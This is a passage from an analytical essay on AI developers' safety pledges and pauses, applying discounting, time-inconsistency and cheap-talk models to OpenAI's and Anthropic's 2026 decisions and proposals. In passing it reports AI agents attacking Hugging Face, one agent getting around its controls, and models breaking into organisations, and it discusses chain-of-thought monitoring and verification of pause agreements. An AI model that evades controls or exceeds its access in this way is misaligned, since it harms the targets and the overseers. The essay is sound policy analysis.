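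A pledge made years in advance would also survive if its benefit came only one year after its cost. Eight years before the trigger, the company would value the cost at 33.3 and the benefit at 46.2, and would prefer to keep the pledge at every date from then on. This company would prefer to keep the pledge only if the gap were shorter than two years. A more impatient company, with k above 0.5, would refuse to pause even with a one-year gap.

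Beta-delta discounting gives a different result. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, the company values the benefit at 90 whether it is one year away or four. Because 90 is less than 100, the company would pause only when the harm was close enough to count as immediate. This might describe a company that ignores warnings and then stops work within days of an accident.

Both versions assume that a late pause would still work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the monthly chance of catastrophe. A developer would have to halve that chance almost six times to bring the scenario's most advanced AI system below a set ceiling. Even with all its computing power devoted to safety, the developer would need 2.9 months for each halving and 17.2 months in total, so a company that waited until the harm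 was a year away would start too late.

By the same calculation, six weeks of work would reduce the danger by at most about 28%. The figures come from a scenario, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research is much more productive than he assumes, a short pause could achieve a lot.

Some evidence suggests that company leaders thought the danger was close in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods "as soon as 2027", perhaps faster than monitoring could keep up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But none of this shows how long the companies expected to wait between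 pausing and benefiting from the pause. Anyone who chooses that delay after seeing what a company did can make the hyperbolic formula fit either a pause or a broken promise.

### Pausing after an incident

A company might also pause because an incident has made it expensive to continue. Suppose that after a security breach, continuing would immediately cost the company 30 in lost customers, legal trouble and resignations. Pausing costs 100, so in the short run it is only 70 worse than continuing. The company values the later benefit at 75, even if it is still four years away, so it pauses.

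On this reading, the company is responding to a problem it already faces. Its worry about a distant catastrophe has not grown, and only has to be strong enough to settle a close decision.

This fits OpenAI's pauses well. The company paused training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after another agent got around its controls. Both times it had to repair its security anyway, and continuing to train similar agents in the meantime would have been hard to defend to regulators or customers.

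Anthropic's delay fits less well if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. However, Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A theft of its model weights just after the sale would have been extremely expensive. A company can also learn from incidents elsewhere that its own security is too weak, so incidents may have influenced the delay even if none prompted it.

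The financial cost of the delay is also uncertain. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share offering, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay. Tech Trenches warns against crediting the essay with the rise, because a major index added the company that day, so index funds had to buy its shares. Still, investors don't seem to have treated the six-week delay as a disaster. The company's prospectus had warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

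Amodei has promised to review the delay in January, which may help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic extends the delay during a quiet period, with competitors about to release stronger models, that would suggest it takes the approaching danger seriously. If it starts training as soon as public attention moves on, the other explanation would seem more likely, though Anthropic might just have finished the work.

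### Four proposals from November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed new limits in November. The limits differ a lot in how soon they could apply and how easily anyone could tell whether a company had kept them.

| Proposal | Date it applies | Measure | Judge | Cost to the company now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | None | Perplexity and other tests, with no limit set | Nobody named | Publishing its scores |
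| OpenAI's statement on human control | None | None for loss of control | Nobody named | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period | After each new frontier model | 14 days | Anthropic | Two weeks without its best model for some research |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | If lawmakers pass it | 60 to 90 days for the waiting period; no capability thresholds given | Regulators and licensed outside testers | None until it becomes law |

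Pachocki published his proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a capability level they will not exceed until they can monitor AI systems better. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out for signs of bad behaviour.

His main measure, perplexity, is based on how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the negative of the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test set. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%. At 0.70, the probability is about 50%.

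The scores of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later to below 0.8. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that a model scoring about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects more powerful abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

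The score has already fallen to 0.76, so a limit near 0.70 could soon require OpenAI to stop. This makes the proposal quite different from a 2018 promise about AGI. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, not a proposed limit. Companies will probably find it much harder to agree on a number than to agree to have a limit, because the number would decide which of them had to stop first.

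Pachocki acknowledges that developers train and test on different data, so their perplexity scores aren't comparable without a shared test. He also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could respect the limit and still build something considerably more dangerous. He therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

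The limits would also be shared with other developers, none of which had publicly agreed to them at the time. Tech Trenches criticised an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The same could prove true of Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI did accept one disadvantage immediately, because publishing its scores showed competitors how far it had got.

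A week later, OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. This sounds like a larger sacrifice than the stop-and-assist clause, since under the same principle no other developer would build the technology in OpenAI's place. But OpenAI didn't say how anyone would recognise a loss of control before it happened.

The statement ranks never building superintelligence above building it without human control. But OpenAI is more likely to face a choice between building a system it is fairly sure it can control and letting a competitor build one first. It could sincerely hold the stated preference and still continue if it believed its own system would probably stay under control. Altman was more specific at the United Nations in September, when he said developers should not train a system unless they could first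 make a strong case that it would remain under human control.

Altman acknowledged the gaps in a post accompanying the statement, calling limits on superintelligence "a high-level idea" and saying the details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit (2026)). Construal level theory would predict such abstract wording for a distant event, but Pachocki's post from the same month also concerns future systems and is full of numbers. The documents' different purposes seem to explain their styles better than distance does.

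Anthropic's waiting period is much more concrete. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety research are exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

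Of the four proposals, only this one has a trigger that is certain to recur if Anthropic keeps making progress. Anthropic will therefore have to make the sacrifice it requires repeatedly, and its staff and outside evaluators will have several chances to see whether it does. The weak point is that Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. METR might be able to check some of those decisions through its independent assessment of the company's models and safety practices, which began under an agreement made in October.

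The waiting period may also be easy to keep because it changes little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

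Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has agreed to wait now. Waiting puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors have to wait too, so he could consistently choose 14 days for Anthropic alone and 60 for every developer. The difference could also be another case of people supporting a larger burden when it starts later.

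His proposed legislation has four other parts: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. Regulators could block training as well as commercial releases, a power that none of the other three proposals would give an outsider. The developer would no longer be free to revise its own promise. Until a legislature acts, however, supporting the law requires little of Anthropic beyond arguing for it.

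thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, largely supports the proposed rules but doubts that they would have enough force. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and he thinks a company could write one that satisfied the law without revealing much.

In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. By his account, the companies had let evaluators in by early December but had not given them everything promised, because full access was expensive, annoying and risky for trade secrets. If he is right, practical objections appeared within about three months, though the companies could have foreseen most of them in September. Construal level theory would predict this pattern, but ordinary haste could also produce it.

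### How long an agreed pause can last

Several of these proposals depend on competitors stopping together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that an agreement between two countries to stop can become harder to sustain every month, even if neither country becomes less patient or values the agreement less.

In his main example, one country is six months behind the other. The follower initially makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest through its own research. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

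Suppose both countries agree to pause. They stop improving their models but keep building data centres, so their computing power doubles every six months. In this model, doubling a country's computing power less than doubles its potential research speed, which doubles every year instead. A country that secretly resumes work after two years of pausing does its own research four times as fast as it could have at the start. The follower would then need only 5.74 months to catch up.

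The other country has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond. To deter cheating, both countries have to monitor each other more closely, which costs more. Eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time available falls below 6.89 months.

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can hold |
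|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot hold at all |

These durations depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He chose the values that each country places on winning, avoiding catastrophe and saving money, and took several other inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, unrestrained development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe. He also assumes that the leading country's own time to act stays fixed at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, the agreement fails earlier. Even when the agreement can hold, both countries might still race, because each has reason to race if it expects the other to.

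Gan wrote the paper partly to test a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last 60 months, nearly twice as long as the agreement in his example lasts even when monitoring costs half as much. Combining cheaper monitoring with safety research might extend the agreement further, and so might limiting the construction of new data centres, because growing computing power makes cheating faster.

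In the model, both countries could have predicted when they signed that the agreement would collapse in its nineteenth month, and neither has changed its mind about what it values, though from outside the collapse could look like a failure of will. They could plan for it by agreeing on an end date or by investing in better monitoring during the first year, when there is most time to respond.

The model concerns governments, so applying it to companies requires care. Companies can't inspect each other's data centres as treaty partners might, and researchers move from one company to another. The effect would probably be stronger for closely matched developers. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader but leaves it six months behind, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Amodei says the leading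 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long pause among them would need very good monitoring from the first day.

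## Explanations that need no psychological bias

The two countries in Gan's model end their pause without becoming less patient or caring less about catastrophe. A company could also drop a conditional pledge for ordinary reasons. It might think the trigger has become more likely, have more to lose than when it signed, or have learned that the pledge won't achieve its aim. Or it might never have expected the pledge to bind it.

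### A trigger that becomes more likely

Suppose keeping a pledge would cost a company 100 if the trigger occurred. If the trigger has a 5% chance of occurring, the expected cost is 5. At 60%, it is 60. The higher expected cost doesn't affect what the company should do once the trigger has occurred, as the windfall example showed, but it can give the company a reason to revise the pledge beforehand.

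Whether it does depends on what the company gets from the pledge. Suppose that having the pledge is worth 20, because it attracts careful researchers and reassures regulators, and that fulfilling it would bring the company nothing more. At a forecast of 5%, the company is 15 better off with the pledge than without it. At 20% it breaks even, and at 60% it is 40 worse off. It would therefore want to withdraw the pledge when its forecast passed 20%, which could be years before the trigger.

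If a pledge benefits the company only when the company keeps it, the pledge becomes more attractive as the trigger becomes more likely. With a benefit of 150 and a cost of 100 at the trigger, the expected gain rises from 2.5 to 30 as the trigger's probability rises from 5% to 60%. So a rising probability explains a withdrawn pledge only if the company benefits from making the promise but would lose by keeping it.

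Such a company hasn't changed its preferences. When it signed, it could have written that it would withdraw once the trigger looked more than 20% likely, but publishing this would have ruined the pledge.

### A company with more to lose

A pledge can also become harder to keep. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders when it published its Charter in 2018, but after the restructuring of October 2025, shareholders other than the nonprofit owned 74% of the company. If OpenAI applied the stop-and-assist clause now, it would have to explain to those shareholders why it was helping a competitor.

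Anthropic first published its pause pledge in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that the company signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. As an illustration, if Anthropic paid the full amount evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week, or $6 billion during a six-week delay. It could still use the computers to serve customers or study safety, but these contracts would make a long pause hard to afford.

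Employees who own shares have a personal stake too. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's shares were up 8%, at $99, after the company announced its delay in November 2026. An employee with 10,000 shares would have gained about $73,000. The delay evidently didn't hurt shareholders that day, but a pause that lowered the price by 8% would cost the same employee a similar amount. Some employees who own shares help decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

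Higher stakes multiply the effect of a higher probability. If the cost of keeping a pledge rises from 100 to 1,000 and the chance of having to keep it rises from 5% to 60%, the expected cost goes from 5 to 600.

However, a company that expects its stakes to grow can take this into account when it makes a promise. From the Charter's definition of AGI, OpenAI could see in 2018 that whoever was close to building it would have a lot to lose by stopping. It may not have foreseen that outside shareholders would own most of the company by then. Growing stakes explain a reversal best when the company didn't expect the growth, or when the growth brings in new people with a say in the decision.

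### Learning that a pledge won't work

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each developer can slow only its own work. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether rivals join.

Suppose a pause costs 100 and is worth 150 if rivals join but only 50 if they don't. A company that sees a 60% chance of rivals joining values the pause at 110 and signs a pledge to pause. If it later puts the chance at 30%, the pause is worth only 80 and the company backs out. It wants the same things as before, and it would still pause if its rivals agreed to.

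A company can also learn that it can't achieve a safeguard. When it pledges to pause, it assumes that it will eventually finish the safeguards and resume work. If it can't, a pause meant to last months becomes indefinite. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for version 3.0, citing RAND's report on security.

Learning should sometimes lead developers to strengthen their pledges. If the people who wrote the pledges weren't prone to being too hopeful, good surprises should roughly balance bad ones. Zhu's figures don't show whether they do, because the answer depends on how one counts new commitments. The surprises also weren't independent, since a government that fails to act disappoints every developer at once.

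### A rational planner who abandons the plan

A planner can abandon a plan even without learning anything new. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, studied a government that has a fixed, agreed goal and knows exactly what its policies will do. If the government can choose again later, it will generally depart from the best plan it could have announced at the start, because people have already acted on what they expected it to do and it no longer needs to influence those actions.

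Patents are one of their examples. A government has good reason to promise an inventor a patent before the invention exists, because the promise encourages the work. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. In another example, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and would rather not pay for dams. But people build there anyway because they expect the government to protect their houses, and it then builds the dams.

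Kydland and Prescott show the problem with two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, citizens make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how citizens' decisions depend on policy. A government that chooses its second policy only when the second period arrives will set

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

If it could fix that policy from the beginning, it would instead set

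(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The additional term measures how the policy people expect in the second period affects what they do in the first. By the second period they have already acted, so the government ignores the term.

A pledge can work in the same way. Suppose a company gains 60 before the trigger if people believe its pledge, because talented researchers join and rivals adopt similar policies. Keeping the pledge then means losing 100 and gaining 70. Beforehand, the company prefers making and keeping the pledge to having none, by 60 + 70 − 100 = 30. At the trigger it already has the 60, so it compares 70 with 100 and breaks the pledge.

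The company in this example doesn't discount the future. Kydland and Prescott write that the problem "is not due to myopia", because the planner considers the effect of each decision on the entire future. The problem also doesn't require unforeseen shocks or a conflict between the government's goals and its citizens', according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics. Unlike Jackson and Yariv's result, it doesn't depend on disagreement within a group. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it can arise even when every household has identical tastes.

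If researchers and rivals can foresee that the company will break its pledge, they won't respond to it, and the company gets nothing instead of 30. The company would therefore want to make its pledge binding. This weakens one of the usual tests for present bias. Someone who pays to lock up their own savings probably has inconsistent preferences, but a company might want to bind itself just because others would then trust it.

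The same reasoning applies to a developer that makes a pledge hoping rivals will follow. If they don't, it has an obvious reason to drop its pledge. Even if they do, it may be tempted to drop its pledge once their policies are in place, and only the fear that rivals would do the same might stop it.

### Promises as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much such a message can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants something slightly different. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the message is, in a sense, more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

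Suppose a company knows the chance, from 0 to 1, that it will keep its pledge. Regulators consider every value equally likely and want their trust to match the true chance, while the company wants them to overestimate it by 0.1. If the company named an exact figure, regulators would subtract 0.1, so the company would add another 0.1, and no exact figure would be believable.

Two vague statements can still be credible. Companies with a chance below 0.3 make the weaker statement and the rest make the stronger one, so regulators estimate 0.15 or 0.65. A company at 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by switching. If companies wanted an overestimate of only 0.02, up to five statements could be credible. If they wanted 0.25 or more, no statement would be informative.

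The model contains one message and one response, with no delay, so hyperbolic discounting plays no role. The vagueness comes from a conflict of interest, so a company might be vague about next month for the same reason it is vague about 2035.

Whether anyone should believe a promise to pause depends on what the company would do if others believed it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a promise self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it. In one of their examples, two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, but if only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the worker gets 5. A promise to work hard is worthless here because each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does.

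In another example, two hunters each get 9 if they both hunt stag and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, but someone who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would make it too, because they get 8 if the other hunter hunts stag and only 7 otherwise. The economist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises aren't credible. Farrell and Rabin think this argument has merit but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

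A developer that would rather race even if everyone else stopped is like a partner who slacks off even when the other does their share. If it would gladly stop as long as the others did, it is more like a hunter in a stag hunt, and a conditional pledge might help it coordinate with them. Both kinds of developer would publicly call for everyone to slow down, so outsiders can't tell them apart by that call alone.

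Cheap talk in this strict sense doesn't systematically fool anyone, because the regulators know the company's incentives and adjust for them. But some people who relied on Anthropic's pledge felt betrayed when version 3.0 came out, so they presumably took it more literally than people would in the model. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people don't seem to lie or doubt each other as much as game theory suggests they should.

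A public pledge isn't entirely cheap talk, since breaking it brings criticism and can upset staff. The term fits OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause better than Anthropic's pause pledge, because outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is ignoring the clause.

### What each account predicts

None of these accounts was designed for AI developers' pledges, so the predictions below are inferences.

| Account | When the company revises the pledge | How vague the original text is | What reasons it gives | Whether it ever pauses at a cost |
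|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | As the cost gets closer, possibly years ahead | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Yes, if the benefit is close too |
| Construal level theory | When the trigger starts to feel close | Clear about purpose, vague about procedure | Practical obstacles, including ones it could have foreseen | Less readily as the trigger approaches |
| Changing probability | When forecasts of the trigger rise | No clear prediction | The event is now likely | Yes, if pausing is worth the cost once the trigger occurs |
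| Growing stakes | After major investment or growth | No clear prediction | Competition and duties to investors | Yes, but mostly when the pause is short or inexpensive |
| Learning | After a particular discovery | Vague where the writers lacked knowledge | The discovery itself | Yes, if the evidence favours pausing |
| Cheap talk | When someone might enforce it, or never | Vague where the company's interests differ from the public's | Whatever sounds most acceptable | Only if it would have paused anyway |

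Several of these explanations could apply to the same company. A developer might write a vague promise because it doesn't know enough, then revise it because its investors have more to lose.

### How the record compares

The date of Anthropic's version 3.0 doesn't favour any of these accounts. In February 2026, the company was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold, so the downsides of pausing were closer and more likely than before. Anthropic was also larger, and it had learned more about its tests and about governments. Any of these changes could have led to a revision at about that time.

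OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause isn't much more informative. Under most of the accounts, OpenAI would have wanted to escape the clause by 2026, but the unchanged text doesn't show whether it wanted to, since nobody was likely to enforce the clause.

Vague text about distant capability levels, such as Anthropic's undefined later safety levels, fits both construal level theory and plain ignorance. Missing details help distinguish the two when a company could have supplied them without knowing anything about future technology. OpenAI didn't need to understand AGI to name the people who would apply the stop-and-assist clause or to give them a deadline. Its failure to do so fits abstraction or cheap talk better than ignorance.

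Companies are sometimes vague about the present too. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights, and said the companies had chosen to undertake them immediately. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) found that the wording was often too vague to make clear what a company had to do. Psychological distance can't explain this vagueness, but a conflict of interest could, as could the difficulty of finding wording that companies with very different businesses would all sign.

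Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3.0 fit the learning account best. Outsiders can check some of them, including RAND's assessment and the lack of government action. But even if the reasons are all accurate, Anthropic might have dropped the pledge because of competition and listed them afterwards. Anthropic had also foreseen one of the obstacles it cited, the difficulty of achieving some safeguards alone, so that reason is harder to count as learning.

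The pauses of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the most cynical version of cheap talk, in which developers care only about looking responsible. They fit better with a milder version, in which developers worry about the risks but never meant their written policies to determine when they would stop. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have paused to fulfill a pledge.

The pauses were also limited enough for a company with growing stakes to accept. Anthropic's delay applied only to an unreleased generation of models, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could keep using the existing ones. According to Mathur, Amodei said American models were generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, though it uses up a larger share of the gap between American companies.

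The record is evidence against the simple view that companies never make sacrifices. But a company could have accepted a six-week delay whether its stakes were growing, it was learning, or it discounted hyperbolically. A much longer pause, with competitors pulling ahead, would be harder to explain by growing stakes.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

The detailed histories cover two companies, and the broader comparisons cover only about a dozen. These companies watch one another, hire from the same pool of researchers and sometimes make their standards depend on what rivals do. If three of them weaken a promise in the same year, the three changes may amount to little more than one independent event.

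Between 2018 and 2026, AGI came to seem closer and more likely, while the developers grew richer and learned more. Because these changes happened together in so few companies, no statistical method can separate their effects. Rost (2026) faces a similar problem in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six arrangements for governing AI, including developers' voluntary commitments. Oversight looks weaker where the systems are more capable, but the institutions in those cases are also weaker, for reasons that may have nothing to do with capability. Rost concludes that six cases can reveal a pattern without establishing its cause.

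People also notice pledges mainly when companies drop them. Suppose developers have made 40 pledges and dropped 10. If journalists write about eight of the dropped pledges and three of the 30 kept ones, 73% of the pledges in the news will be broken, compared with 25% of all pledges. The stop-and-assist clause and Anthropic's pause pledge attracted attention partly because critics thought the companies were abandoning them.

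Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by examining every company that signed the White House commitments, whether or not anyone had complained about it. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence that, by the end of 2024, each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

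These scores are some evidence against the view that voluntary promises mean nothing, but the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, but companies have good reasons to keep such measures secret, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it. Most of these commitments were much easier to keep than a promise to pause.

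The stated reasons for a revision are also weak evidence, because companies choose which ones to publish. Even honest people can misremember why they made a decision, particularly when critics have since accused them of breaking a promise. Karnofsky is unusually candid about pressure inside Anthropic, but he wrote his account while defending the new policy.

The most serious gap is that nobody outside these companies seems to have private records of what the people who wrote the pledges expected. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's leaders in 2018 thought they would stop competing or thought the question would never come up.

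### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Private forecasts made when a company signs a pledge would help most in distinguishing cheap talk from learning. Each person involved could estimate how likely the trigger was, what the company would have to give up to keep the pledge, and whether it would keep it, then seal the answers until the trigger occurred or the company revised the pledge. If they had expected to abandon the pledge all along, cheap talk would be the most likely explanation. If they had expected to keep it but badly misjudged their rivals, learning would be a better explanation.

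If the forecasts were accurate and the company still broke a pledge it had sincerely expected to keep, a psychological bias would become much more plausible. The planner in Kydland and Prescott's model can foresee its own reversal, so it wouldn't sincerely expect to keep the pledge. Researchers would still have to check that the same people were in charge when the company made the pledge and when it broke it, and that their preferences hadn't changed for some other reason.

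A proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues could provide part of this evidence. Developers would record important decisions before acting on them, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An independent supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary. Courts can sometimes obtain similar material, as Sutskever's testimony shows, but usually years later and only on the matters in dispute.

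A sudden setback in AI research would also be a useful test. If most forecasters moved AGI back by ten years, a company that had weakened its pledge because the trigger was close or likely might strengthen it again. So might a company that makes promises only when it doesn't expect to have to act on them soon. The setback would give no such reason to a company that had weakened its pledge because it learned that a safeguard was impossible, or because of its investors, if it still had as many of them.

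Developers could also show how they regard their pledges by letting someone else enforce them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that would allow an outside supervisor to stop certain training runs and releases. As far as they could tell in October 2026, no leading developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Refusing such a contract wouldn't prove that a pledge was insincere, because a sincere company might want to be free to change course if circumstances changed. Signing one would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because a company that never meant to pause would be giving an outsider the power to make it pause.
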